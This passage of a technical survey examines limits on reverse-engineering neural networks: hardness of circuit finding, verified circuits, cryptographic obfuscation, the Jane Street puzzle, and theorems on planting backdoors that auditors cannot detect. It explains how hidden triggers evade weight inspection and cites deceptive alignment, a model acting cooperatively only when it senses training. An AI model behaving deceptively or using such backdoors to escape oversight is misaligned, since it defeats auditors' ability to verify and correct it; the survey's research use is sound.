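- which neurons break the behaviour when someone removes them or fixes their values
- how many neurons someone can remove before the behaviour breaks
- which neurons change the output when someone replaces their values with those from another input.

Many of these queries are NP-hard. In the local version of the basic query, one can check a proposed circuit by running it once on each known input, but a network with n neurons has 2^n subsets of neurons to consider. The global version is harder to check because a proposed circuit must agree with the network on every possible input. Adolfi and colleagues prove that some queries are hard for Σ₂ᵖ, a class of problems that ask whether some object exists that passes a test for every possible input. Most complexity theorists believe this class contains problems harder than any in NP.

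The difficulty remains for shallow networks. An algorithm whose running time grew exponentially only with a small quantity, such as the number of layers, might be acceptable, but Adolfi and colleagues find evidence against any such algorithm for many queries. Many queries are also hard to approximate. No efficient method can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, or within any chosen factor of it. Under standard complexity assumptions, there are also no efficient methods that are right with high probability, or on all but a small number of instances. *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering* draws the same conclusion about basic circuit queries and presents it as a challenge to cognitive scientists who expect full access to a network's internals to provide a shortcut to understanding it.

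These are worst-case results, so an algorithm could still succeed on every network people train. Adolfi and colleagues defend worst-case analysis by arguing that researchers know little about which instances arise in practice. They also cite experiments in which current methods give conflicting results or find circuits that don't reproduce the network's behaviour. Computational hardness might explain these failures, but so might poor methods.

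### What an efficient search can find

Adolfi and colleagues also identify an easier query, which is to find a quasi-minimal circuit. Such a circuit reproduces the behaviour and contains at least one neuron whose removal would break it. Binary search finds one by ordering the neurons and removing the first half, then removing more if the rest still works or putting some back if it doesn't. The search ends when removing one more neuron would break the circuit. A network with a million neurons needs only about 20 tests.

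A quasi-minimal circuit can still contain many unnecessary parts. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) compare several definitions of minimality on a toy network with two input bits and six components. Component v1 returns the second bit, v2 and v3 both return the first bit, v4 and v5 both return the parity of the two bits, and v6 always returns 0. The output is the parity of all six values, which always equals the second bit.

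| Components kept | Effect of removing more | Type of minimality |
|---|---|---|
| v1 | Nothing is left | Smallest possible |
| v2, v4 | No smaller part of this circuit works | Subset-minimal |
| v1, v2, v3 | Removing any one breaks it, but v1 works alone | Locally minimal |
| All six | Removing v1 breaks it, but v6 is unnecessary | Quasi-minimal |

If binary search starts removing components from v1, it returns all six. The table also shows that more than one circuit can match the network on every input. The circuit with v1 copies the second bit, while the one with v2 and v4 calculates it from two other values.

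### Circuits with proofs

Most methods for finding circuits test them on a finite sample of inputs. Hadad and colleagues instead use neural network verifiers, programs that try to prove a statement about a network's output for every input in a continuous region. The researchers join the network and a copy of the proposed circuit into one network with a shared input. The verifier tries to prove that the two outputs stay within a fixed tolerance of each other throughout a small region around each chosen image. Their algorithm goes through the components one at a time and removes a component only if the verifier can prove that the circuit still matches the network without it.

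They compared this with the same algorithm using ordinary tests on sampled inputs. The networks process images, and their components are either neurons or filters, which detect small patterns across an image.

| Task | Components in the network | Average kept using samples | Sampled circuits that pass verification | Average kept using proofs | Average time using proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
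| Steering a taxiing aircraft | 8 filters | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |
| Recognising digits | 31 neurons | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Recognising traffic signs | 48 filters | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Recognising objects | 72 filters | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |

The sampling method averaged less than a second per task, but most of its circuits failed somewhere in the regions around the images. The circuits with proofs all passed and were only slightly larger. But each proof covers small changes to just three images, so it does not show that the circuit matches the network on every image. Some circuits are also not much simpler than the network, since the digit network needed about half its neurons to handle three images of the same digit.

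Hadad and colleagues can sometimes prove that a circuit is the smallest possible. They look for small sets of components whose removal breaks the full network. If adding components never breaks a working circuit, then every working circuit must include at least one component from each of these sets. This condition fails in the toy network, where adding v2 to v1 gives the wrong output. However, they prove that the condition can hold if the test also covers a suitable range of values for the removed components.

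The smallest selection that includes a component from every set gives a lower limit on the circuit's size. Finding this selection is NP-complete in general, but modern solvers often find it. The digit network is small, with only 4,991 sets of up to three neurons to test. In some runs, the circuit from the one-at-a-time algorithm was as small as the lower limit, which proves that it was the smallest possible.

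Larger networks are harder to check because every test requires a verifier and verification is NP-hard. The digit network has 10,479 weights, and each attempt to remove one of its 31 neurons took about 20 seconds on average. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers are still limited on state-of-the-art models.

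## Can obfuscation hide a model inside visible weights?

Trained weights are hard to read even though nobody tried to make them so. Someone who wanted to hide how a network works could also scramble its weights while keeping its predictions the same. Cryptographers call this obfuscation. They study it for computer programs, but their results apply to neural networks too, because a network can carry out the steps of a program.

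### Networks as circuits

A Boolean circuit computes a function by passing bits through AND, OR and NOT gates. Any program that runs for a limited time on inputs of a fixed length has an equivalent circuit. A ReLU network can compute each gate. If x and y are 0 or 1, then "not x" is 1 − x, "x and y" is ReLU(x + y − 1), and "x or y" is 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y). The network needs about one unit per gate, plus units that carry values between layers.

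A network can also be translated into a circuit, since computers already perform its finite-precision arithmetic with logic gates. Anyone with an obfuscator for circuits could therefore convert a trained network to a circuit, obfuscate the circuit and convert the result back into a network. The new network would return exactly the same probabilities after every prefix. Its weights would look nothing like trained ones, so an observer could easily see that someone had tampered with them but might not be able to work out what they contained.

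### The virtual black box

The most ambitious goal of obfuscation is to make a program's code no more useful than the ability to run it. In *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2012) call a program a "virtual black box" if anything that can be efficiently computed from its code can also be efficiently computed by querying it. If an obfuscator could do this for every network, all the hardness results for queries would also apply to someone with the weights.

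Barak and colleagues, who first presented this work in 2001, proved that no obfuscator can stop every program's code from revealing more than its outputs do. They used two programs that share two secret strings, α and β. Program C returns β on the input α and a string of zeros on every other input. Program D takes a program as input, runs it on α and returns 1 if the result is β. If the secrets are 128 bits long, someone who can only query C and D has less than one chance in 10^38 of guessing either secret at each attempt, so they can't tell C from a program that always returns zeros. But someone with the code can run D on it, and the result is 1 for C and almost certainly 0 for the all-zeros program. Obfuscating both C and D doesn't prevent this, because the obfuscated versions must still behave in the same way as the originals.

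Extending this to a single circuit uses one-way functions and produces a family of circuits. An efficient observer who can only query a circuit from this family cannot distinguish one particular bit of information about it from a coin flip. But an efficient algorithm can reconstruct the entire original circuit from any program that computes the same function, even if an obfuscator with unlimited time scrambled that program. If factoring is hard, the family can consist of constant-depth threshold circuits, which are among the networks that Angluin and Kharitonov proved hard to learn with queries.

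Some functions therefore can't be extracted by queries but are easy to extract from any weights that compute them. Barak and colleagues admit that their example is somewhat contrived. It rules out a method that turns every network into a virtual black box, but it doesn't settle whether something useful could be hidden in a particular network.

### Indistinguishability obfuscation

Barak and colleagues also proposed a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation (iO), which later proved achievable under standard cryptographic assumptions. An indistinguishability obfuscator is an efficient randomised algorithm that rewrites a circuit without changing the function it computes. If two circuits have the same size and return the same output on every input, no efficient test can tell their obfuscated versions apart.

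*Exact Non-Identity Check and Gate-Teleportation-Based Indistinguishability Obfuscation are NP-hard* (2025) describes a simple but very slow way to meet this definition. The obfuscator lists all circuits of the same size as the original that compute the same function, then returns the first in alphabetical order. Two equivalent circuits of equal size therefore produce the same obfuscated circuit, so no one can tell from it which one the designer started with.

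The method in this example would count as iO even if the circuit that comes first were easy to read, because the definition guarantees only that obfuscation hides the differences between equivalent circuits. If every circuit for a function reveals a secret, as in the family of functions that Barak and colleagues constructed, the obfuscated circuit reveals it too. But if one circuit of the same size hides the secret, then obfuscating any other circuit for that function also hides it. Otherwise, one could tell the two obfuscated versions apart by looking for the secret.

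For years, every efficient construction depended on assumptions that cryptographers had invented for the purpose, and attackers broke several of them. Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, gave a construction for all polynomial-size circuits from four assumptions that researchers had already studied for other reasons:

- **SXDH:** in certain algebraic groups, an observer who sees a fixed element g raised to the secret powers x and y cannot efficiently tell g raised to the power xy from a random element.
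- **Learning with errors:** linear equations modulo a prime look random if every equation contains a small error.
- **Learning parity with noise over large fields:** the same is true if most equations are exactly right and a few are completely wrong.
- **Local pseudorandom generators:** some function stretches a short random string into a longer one that looks random, even though each output bit depends on only a fixed number of input bits.

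The third assumption is related to the one behind the hardness of HMMs, but its arithmetic is modulo a large prime instead of 2, and its noise rate falls as the problem grows. Researchers already knew how to build iO from the other three assumptions and a special pseudorandom generator, whose output is a quadratic function of the secret part of its seed. The third assumption supplies the missing step, a way to construct that generator. Jain and colleagues make an ordinary seed public, masked by noisy linear equations. Few of the equations are wrong, so a short secret correction can repair the errors, and the generator's output becomes quadratic in a short secret.

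All four assumptions have to hold in a strong form, against attackers whose running time grows faster than any polynomial. A large quantum computer would break SXDH. According to Branco, Jain and Srinivasan (2025), the main open question in the area is whether iO can resist quantum computers. The current candidates for quantum-resistant iO use lattices, which also underlie learning with errors. They all rely on new assumptions, many of which researchers have broken.

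### What obfuscation costs

Obfuscation that is efficient in theory can still produce programs too large to use. *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026) reviews how much obfuscation increases a program's size. In one early line of constructions, a formula of size s became a program of size about s^10.92, which later work reduced to s^5. For a formula of size 1,000, that is a reduction from about 10^33 to 10^15, ignoring constant factors. Later constructions for circuits produce a program twice the size of the original, plus an amount that is polynomial in the circuit's depth, input length and security level but can still be enormous.

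*Diamond iO* (Suegami, Bottazzi and Park, 2025) describes iO as far from practical. One cause is that evaluating an obfuscated circuit usually requires a nested round of encryption for every input bit. The paper replaces these rounds with matrix products. Suegami and Bottazzi belong to Machina iO, a project that the Ethereum Foundation supports. A newsletter about the project, *The First Steps Toward Practical iO?*, reports that obfuscating a 4-bit circuit can take more than six hours and produce a 50-gigabyte file. A four-bit function has only 16 possible inputs, so its complete table would fit on one line. The project's roadmap, PSE's *Machina iO*, lists obfuscation at 64 bits or more as a goal for 2026.

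Other estimates are far worse. Crowdfund Insider's *Ethereum Co-Founder Vitalik Buterin Calls Obfuscation Cryptography’s Ultimate Challenge* reports that Buterin thinks the leading constructions would take longer than the lifetime of the universe to run, even at modest levels of security. So nobody is about to obfuscate a language model this way, but the theory matters here because it shows what a general extraction procedure would have to overcome.

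### What an obfuscated sequence model can hide

Obfuscation cannot protect anything that queries already reveal, because the obfuscated network gives the same answers as the original. If a network predicts the noisy parity HMM with 100 random bits, obfuscation may make its weights meaningless, but 100 forward passes are still enough to recover the secret set. Liu and Moitra's algorithm also uses only queries, so every low-rank sequence model remains learnable after obfuscation.

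Barak and colleagues also note that any function a learner can recover exactly from queries is trivial to obfuscate, even by the strictest definition. The obfuscator queries the program, learns an explicit description of its function and publishes that description. The description contains nothing that queries could not reveal, but it may be readable.

Obfuscation can hide which hidden states the designer of a low-rank model chose. In Vavasis's square, two sets of three hidden states lead to identical predictions. Suppose a designer builds a network from one set, and a network of the same size built from the other would return exactly the same rounded probabilities. After iO, no efficient procedure can tell which set the designer used. The predictions are still easy to learn, and either set explains them equally well, so hiding the choice matters only to someone who wants to know how the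 original program worked.

A designer can hide much more in a model with a large rank. One such model emits 100 random bits and then a pseudorandom function of them. Queries cannot reveal this model, but someone might still find the function's secret key K in the weights, which would give them a short, complete description of the model. The designer can use iO to prevent that.

The argument uses a pseudorandom function whose key K can be "punctured" at an input x. The punctured key computes the function everywhere except at x, where the true value, a single bit, looks random to anyone without K. Cryptographers can build such functions from any one-way function. Suppose one network uses K, and another uses the punctured key and a stored copy of the correct bit at x. They compute the same function, so if they are the same size, no efficient test can tell them apart after obfuscation. An efficient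 procedure that extracted K from the first would therefore also extract it from the second. But anyone with the punctured key could build the second network by guessing the stored bit, then run the procedure on it. If the procedure returned K, they could compute the true bit and check their guess. If it failed, they would learn that the guess was probably wrong. Since the bit is supposed to look random to them, no efficient procedure can extract K.

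If indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) and one-way functions exist, no efficient extraction procedure works for every network, even with full access to the weights. However, the proof involves hiding a cryptographic key rather than a small HMM, because a small HMM would have a small rank.

### A game about hidden triggers

Someone who cannot recover a whole model might still hope to recognise when it is behaving abnormally. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this task as a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker plants a backdoor, a change that makes a function return a different output on a "trigger" input. The functions return 0 or 1 and belong to a class that both players know, such as decision trees of a certain size. The game has four steps:

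1. The attacker chooses a distribution over inputs and an original function from the class.
2. Chance draws the trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker sees the trigger and chooses another function from the class. It must differ from the original on the trigger, but on no more than a fraction ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, with equal probability, and has to say which.

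The defender sees the function's complete description, as someone with a network's weights would. The attacker must choose the original function before seeing the trigger. Suppose each function in the class returns 1 on a single input and 0 on all others. An attacker who already knew the trigger could choose an original function that returns 1 on it, and an altered function that returns 1 on some other random input. Whether given the original or the altered function, the defender would see an input on which it returns 0, and could do no better than guess.

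With unlimited computation, the defender's chances depend on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the function class, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. The VC dimension also determines how many examples a learner needs. If the class has VC dimension d and the attacker alters a fraction ε of inputs, the best defender loses with probability proportional to dε, up to a maximum of one half, which is the probability of losing by guessing. Detection therefore works only if altered inputs are much rarer than one in d.

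The winning strategy is to relearn the function. The defender labels random inputs with the suspect function, learns a fresh predictor from them and applies it to the input in question. If ε is one in a million, a sample of about 200,000 examples has at least an 80 per cent chance of containing no altered input. The defender repeats the process with new samples, and if most of the predictions disagree with the suspect function, the input is probably a trigger. For a VC dimension of 100, the bound in the proof gives the defender a success rate of about 99.8 per cent.

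This strategy takes exponential time in general because it uses a slow learning method. If an efficient algorithm can learn the class from random examples, the defender can use that instead, so every efficiently learnable class is efficiently defendable.

### Reading the mechanism

A defender can sometimes succeed without learning the function. A decision tree tests one input bit at a time, branches on the result, and returns the value at the leaf it reaches. Christiano and colleagues show that, when inputs are uniformly random, a defender only has to follow the given input's path through the tree and reject the input if the leaf is too deep.

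Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves. An input reaches a leaf at depth 30 only if 30 of its bits have particular values, so a random input reaches a leaf at least that deep with probability at most 1,000/2^30, or about one in a million. The trigger is random with respect to the original tree, so it almost always reaches a shallower leaf there. If it also reached a leaf shallower than depth 30 in the altered tree, the two paths together would fix fewer than 60 bits, and the trees would disagree on every input that matched those bits, which is more than one input in 2^60. If the attacker may change the output on only one input in 2^60, the trigger must therefore reach a leaf at depth 30 or more in the altered tree.

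This takes a single evaluation of the tree and no examples. Christiano and colleagues call such a defence mechanistic, because it uses how the function computes its output as well as the output itself. They would like to find more mechanistic defences, but an example from Thomas Read shows why that could be difficult. A defence might check whether an input sends an unusual combination of values to some gate in a formula. Read rewrote a formula with a single trigger so that every gate receives each combination of values on at least one in eight random inputs. The trigger then produces no unusual combination at any single gate, although the formula is not obfuscated in the cryptographic sense.

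### When the defender cannot win

For polynomial-size circuits, Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defence exists if indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) and one-way functions exist. The attacker's original function is an obfuscated pseudorandom function. After seeing the trigger, the attacker punctures the key at that input, stores the opposite of the correct output and obfuscates the result. The altered function differs from the original only on the trigger.

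The proof that the defender fails uses an intermediate circuit that has the punctured key but stores the correct value. This circuit computes the same function as the original, so iO makes the two indistinguishable. Changing the stored value gives the altered function, and to detect that change a defender would need to know the pseudorandom function's value at the punctured input. No efficient defender can therefore do noticeably better than random guessing, even with the complete circuit and the trigger. The difficulty is entirely computational. These circuits have only polynomial VC dimension, so a defender with unlimited time would almost always win.

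It is unknown whether efficient defence is possible for Boolean formulas, which are weaker than general circuits. Kearns and Valiant's result implies that formulas are hard to learn, but defence may be easier than learning.

The researchers are interested in backdoors because of deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system behaves cooperatively when it detects signs of training and differently when those signs are absent. They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their iO construction, but find it more plausible that it would produce a model that is obfuscated in an informal sense. They also note that people who train a model have its data and training history, which the defender in the game lacks. In their construction, anyone with the original key K could easily find the trigger.

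### The Jane Street puzzle

The trading firm Jane Street published a neural network as a puzzle, with all its weights, and asked people to work out what it did. The network takes a short text and returns 0 for almost every input. A function that always returns 0 would therefore pass as a perfect extraction if the two were compared on random inputs. Jane Street's account describes how a university student named Alex eventually solved the puzzle.

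Alex saw at once that nobody had trained this network, because all its weights were whole numbers. The last two layers compare 16 numbers with 16 stored ones. For a computed value v and a stored value x, they calculate

ReLU(v − x − 1) − 2 ReLU(v − x) + ReLU(v − x + 1),

which is 1 if v equals x and 0 for any other whole number. The final unit adds up the 16 results and subtracts 15, so the output is 1 only if every number matches.

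The rest was harder, and the network had about 2,500 linear layers in total. Alex tried to find a matching input by treating the network as a system of equations. He merged units that only copied values and removed other redundancies, which reduced the network from about 2 million nodes to 75,000, but a solver still did not finish. He then worked out the range of values each node could take and rewrote the problem in true-or-false variables. A day of computation reduced the number of variables from 200,000 to 20,000, and then progress stopped.

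Alex made the breakthrough by considering what a puzzle designer would choose. A function that resisted every solver might be a cryptographic hash, which turns a text into a short string of bits and is designed to be hard to reverse. The layer widths repeated in 32 identical blocks, a pattern that fitted several common hash functions. He ran texts through the network, compared its internal values with the output of each candidate, and found that MD5, which produces 128 bits, matched.

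This guess was supported by tests but not quite right. For texts longer than 32 characters, the network's values differed from MD5's. Alex matched groups of neurons to the variables in a standard MD5 program and traced the error to the first seven layers, which stored the text's length incorrectly. He could then write a modified version of MD5 that accounted for the error. Jane Street told him the bug was an accident.

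By this point, Alex had recovered the algorithm in the weights, including a mistake that its designers had not noticed. He could do this because the network had a regular structure. Its designers had built it from standard parts and had not tried to obfuscate it. But he still did not know which input would produce a 1. The 16 stored numbers were the MD5 hash of that input, and understanding each step of MD5 did not let him run it backwards. Websites store passwords as hashes for the same reason. Anyone who steals the file can test guesses but cannot read the passwords directly.

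Alex therefore had to guess the answer. Jane Street had made it easy to find by choosing two lowercase English words separated by a space and leaving hints about this format, including the sample input "vegetable dog". Alex had already tried the 100 million pairs from a list of the 10,000 most common words. The answer was not among them, and he found it only after switching to a longer list.

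## What do undetectable backdoors prove about reading weights?

People can tell from obfuscated weights that someone has tampered with a network. A hidden change is harder to guard against if the weights still look like the result of ordinary training. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) formally defined such changes and proved that they are possible. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a network that approves or rejects loans. The company could keep a secret method for slightly changing any application so that the network approves it, and the bank wants to find out whether the company has done this.

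### What "undetectable" means

A backdoor in this sense comes with a secret key. Anyone who has the key can take an input and quickly find a nearby input that the network classifies differently. Here the bank has to judge the whole network, whereas the defender in the game that Christiano and colleagues studied has to judge a particular input.

The definition compares two training procedures, an honest one and an altered one. Both make random choices, so each produces a distribution over networks. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can tell the two distributions apart. Every efficient test must label a network "altered" with almost the same probability in both cases, and the difference must shrink faster than any fixed power of 1/n as the problem size n grows. An efficient test that labels 3 per cent of honest networks "altered" will therefore do the same for very nearly 3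 per cent of altered ones.

Goldwasser and colleagues distinguish two main versions of undetectability. In the black-box version, a test for the backdoor can only choose inputs and look at the outputs. In the white-box version, the test receives a complete description of the network, including every weight. A black-box theorem therefore limits extraction by queries, while a white-box theorem also limits procedures that read the weights.

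### Backdoors that queries cannot reveal

The first theorem relies on digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone can check the signature with a public key, but nobody without the secret key can efficiently forge a signature. Cryptographers can build signature schemes from any one-way function, so the existence of these schemes is one of the weakest assumptions in cryptography. If they exist, every procedure for training a classifier has an altered version that plants a black-box undetectable backdoor in the classifier. The backdoor is also "non-replicable", meaning that seeing examples of adjusted inputs doesn't help an observer make new ones.

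The theorem also covers networks that output a number in a fixed range, such as the probability that the next bit is 1. If the honest network has low rank, Liu and Moitra's algorithm can learn it from queries. It would almost certainly return an equally good model of the altered network, with no sign of the backdoor. If its results differed noticeably between the two networks, it would be an efficient test for telling them apart, which the theorem rules out.

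Even with the weights, no efficient procedure can find an input on which the altered network and the original differ. But inspecting the weights may reveal that a backdoor exists. Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge this, and *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes the signature check as easy to discover by inspection. An extractor that reads weights could therefore report that the network checks signatures, but it would have no input that triggers the backdoor. Alex was in a similar position on finding MD5 in the Jane Street puzzle.

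### Backdoors that efficient readers cannot find

The white-box theorem applies to a narrower class, networks that use random Fourier features. These networks have one hidden layer, whose incoming weights are drawn at random from a Gaussian distribution, and training adjusts only the output layer. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, for any distribution of training data, this procedure can be altered so that no efficient test can distinguish the resulting networks from normally trained ones, even with access to all the weights and the training data.

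Someone with the key can reverse the classification of any input that is not extremely close to the boundary between the two classes. For an input of d numbers, they need to change at most d^(1/c) of them, where c can be any constant. If d is 10,000 and c is 2, that is at most 100 numbers. However, the theorem describes what happens as networks grow, so it does not guarantee that a backdoor of this size would be secure.

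The proof assumes that quantum computers cannot efficiently solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Encryption designed to resist quantum computers depends on similar assumptions. Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, ran a set of statistical tests and found no difference between altered and unaltered networks. This is consistent with the theorem but is much weaker evidence than a proof. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, under a different assumption.

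The altered procedure runs the agreed training program on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers the program uses. So a bank that verified the program and the data could still receive a backdoored model, unless it also supplied the random numbers or checked where they came from.

The theorem proves that a trainer can hide a backdoor in these random-feature networks from efficient readers, but the backdoor gives the trainer no advantage over an outsider. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that anyone can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples (slightly changed inputs that a network misclassifies) than the key provides.

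### Backdoors that almost no test can find

Bogdanov and colleagues prove a different kind of theorem for a large class of feedforward networks, which pass numbers forward from layer to layer. The networks can have any number of layers, but they must meet these conditions:

- The first layer multiplies the n input numbers by a fixed matrix of Gaussian random numbers and returns m numbers, where m is much smaller than n.
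- The later layers, which training can adjust, do not stretch or shrink distances too unevenly.
- The inputs are whole numbers in a limited range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

The key also lets its holder take any input and find a second input for which the network gives almost the same output. Bogdanov and colleagues call such a pair a collision. They suggest that someone could use collisions to cause false matches or missed detections in a sensitive system.

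The first part of their Theorem 7 shows that the total variation distance between honest and altered networks, with every weight visible, is at most about √(m/n), ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. The bound needs no cryptographic assumption and applies even to tests with unlimited time.

The second part is that without the key, no efficient algorithm can find a collision nearly as close as those the key provides, even given all the weights. This is the only part that needs cryptography, and it rests on another assumption that lattice problems are hard. The ratio of the smallest gap between outputs that an outsider can achieve to the largest gap that the key can leave is at least about 2^(n/m)/√(nm), divided by a number that measures how unevenly the later layers stretch distances. With 10,000 inputs, 100 first-layer outputs and no uneven stretching, this bound is about 10^27, again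 ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

Someone with unlimited time could find the key by trying every possibility, but finding it would not prove that anyone had planted it, because honest networks contain close collisions too. Altered networks differ mainly in that the trainer knows a close collision, which nobody does for an honest network. The trainer could also prove ownership of the network by revealing a collision, which others can check by running the network twice.

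### What an extractor can report

The first part of the theorem limits every extraction procedure. Suppose the distributions of honest and altered weights are within a total variation distance of 0.01, and let R be any procedure that reads weights and produces a report. The report might be "this network has a backdoor" or a particular HMM with fifty states.

The weights for which R gives a chosen report form a set. By the definition of total variation distance, the probabilities that honest and altered weights fall in this set differ by at most 0.01. If R makes random choices, the same bound holds for each choice and therefore on average. So

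|Pr(report | altered weights) − Pr(report | honest weights)| ≤ 0.01.

If R wrongly reports a backdoor in 2 per cent of unaltered networks, it will report one in at most 3 per cent of altered networks. If a coin flip decides which kind of network R receives, R can identify the kind correctly at most 50.5 per cent of the time. Better interpretability methods or faster computers cannot raise these limits, because the argument does not depend on how R works.

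Bogdanov and colleagues describe an efficient test, based on the overall size of the first-layer weights, for which the two probabilities differ by an amount of order √(m/n). Their bound is therefore nearly the best possible. If a company altered every network it trained, an auditor could detect this more reliably by averaging the test over many networks. The number needed is roughly proportional to n/m. For a distance of 0.01, that is on the order of 10,000 independently trained networks.

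The 2022 white-box theorem rules out any efficient test that distinguishes honest networks from altered ones. If an efficient extractor gave different reports on the two kinds of network, and someone could efficiently tell the reports apart, the two steps together would be such a test. A slow extractor might still succeed, because the weights do contain evidence of the change. An efficient extractor could include this evidence in its report, for example by copying out all the weights, but nobody could efficiently recognise it there.

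| Theorem | Networks | What the test can see | Which tests fail | Assumption needed to hide the backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Any classifier | Outputs for chosen inputs | All efficient tests | Secure signatures exist |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random features | One hidden layer with fixed random incoming weights | All the weights | All efficient tests | Lattice problems are hard for quantum computers |
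| Bogdanov and colleagues | Any depth, with a fixed random first layer and the other conditions above | All the weights | All tests, except for a small advantage of about √(m/n) | None |

### Accurate but incomplete models

None of these theorems rules out an extracted model that is accurate on average. A backdoored network must be almost as accurate as an honestly trained one, because otherwise measuring its accuracy would expose the backdoor. Inputs that activate a classifier's backdoor must therefore be very rare in ordinary data. As with other rare inputs, an extracted model could be wrong on all of them and still pass a check on random samples.

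The theorems refute the claim that an efficient extractor can always show everything a network might do. Such an extractor would have to produce a model that matches the network on every input and is clear enough for someone to check efficiently for planted behaviour. Matching the network is easy, because a copy of it reproduces the planted behaviour on every input. But an efficient extractor that always met both requirements would detect the backdoor, which would contradict the theorems.

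Goldwasser and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about safety certificates. Suppose an ideal training method produced networks with no adversarial examples, but an undetectable backdoor could be added to them. A backdoored network would have an adversarial example near every input, yet no efficient test could tell it from an unaltered one. An efficient certifier would therefore have to approve some unsafe networks or reject almost all the safe ones. By the signature theorem, this argument holds for any ideal method if the certifier can only query the network. The argument is weaker for a certifier that reads weights, because the random-feature networks in the white-box theorem have adversarial examples even without a backdoor.

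Omitting the planted behaviour can also be useful. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) prove in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that one can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. Their example is a program that adds numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers on a random 15 per cent of inputs. Suppose n = 100 and we want 27 + 58. We choose a random number, say 40, and use the program to compute 27 + 40 = 67, then 58 − 40 = 18, then 67 + 18 = 85. Each step is wrong about 15 per cent of the time, so the result is right at least 55 per cent of the time. If we repeat this with other random numbers, the most common result is almost certainly correct. An error planted at 27 + 58 has almost no effect, because we hardly ever give the program that pair.

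These methods use only queries, so they work no matter how well an attacker has disguised the weights. They do require the correct labels to follow a suitable pattern, such as being close to a linear function, a polynomial or a shallow decision tree. It is unclear whether labels for photographs or text have this kind of structure. Where the methods work, the cleaned model is enough for someone who only needs good predictions, but it does not show what the original network could do.

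### How far the theorems reach

All these backdoors require a trainer who deliberately alters the training procedure, so the theorems do not show that honest training produces hidden behaviour by accident. But the second part of Bogdanov and colleagues' theorem implies that even honest networks contain close collisions that no efficient algorithm can find. An efficient extractor must therefore miss some true facts about these networks. This holds for typical random weights, not just for the worst possible ones. The missed facts may not matter much in practice, since the theorem does not require the two inputs in a collision to look different to a person. In their experiment, the researchers enlarged the change to an image to increase its effect.

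The white-box theorems also require the first layer to stay random. Most modern networks adjust all their weights during training, which could remove a pattern hidden in the random starting values. In 2023, Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* called extending the result to such networks the big open question. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) explains why the 2022 proof does not carry over. If the weights of a network without a backdoor come from a known random distribution, a proof can state exactly what an altered network has to resemble, but nobody has a formula for the distribution of a pre-trained network's weights.

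That paper and *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* try to extend undetectability to modern image classifiers. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, these results use other assumptions and establish undetectability only against efficient tests or in experiments. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends undetectability to language models using indistinguishability obfuscation, but even its honest networks have to contain obfuscated circuits. This satisfies the definition, which requires honest and backdoored networks to resemble each other but doesn't require either to resemble the networks people normally train.

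The limit on uneven stretching excludes many ordinary classifiers, because a final layer that reduces hundreds of numbers to ten scores sends some very different inputs to the same output. Bogdanov and colleagues therefore tested a network that turns a picture of clothing into a list of numbers describing it. A simple classifier using these numbers was right about 89 per cent of the time, compared with at most 84 per cent for purely linear models, so the conditions still allow a network to learn something useful.

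The first layer of this network reduces 784 pixels to 256 numbers, so √(m/n) is about 0.57. Even without its other factors, the bound allows a distance of 0.57, which would let the best possible test identify altered networks correctly 78 per cent of the time. The researchers did not estimate the actual distance. For √(m/n) to be 0.01, the first layer would have to reduce a one-megapixel greyscale image to 100 numbers.

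They also tried to find collisions in single random layers with 100 inputs. With 10 outputs, the planted collision left a gap of about 10^−10, while the best of three search algorithms got no lower than 0.03. But the first part of the theorem doesn't cover a planted collision this close, because the altered weights are no longer statistically close to honest ones. The researchers think it is plausible that no efficient test could detect the difference, but they have not proved it.

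## Does gradient descent rule out the hard cases?

Most of the hard cases so far depend on a secret, such as the subset in a parity HMM, the key of a pseudorandom function or the key to a backdoor. This gives some reason to hope that they don't occur among networks trained in the usual way. Ordinary training starts from random weights and adjusts them to fit data, without being given the secret. If finding the secret from the data is infeasible, training can't find it either.

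This argument is partly sound, because training is an efficient algorithm and so cannot learn a typical noisy parity from samples if LPN is hard. But the data might contain the secret in some form, and a function that is easy to learn might still be hard to extract from the weights. The argument would be stronger if gradient descent, the usual training method, could learn much less than other efficient algorithms, and there is good evidence that this is often the case.

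### Why the gradient does not reveal a parity

Gradient descent calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the network's average error. The list of these effects is called the gradient. The algorithm then moves each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The usual version, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), estimates the gradient at each step from a small batch of examples.

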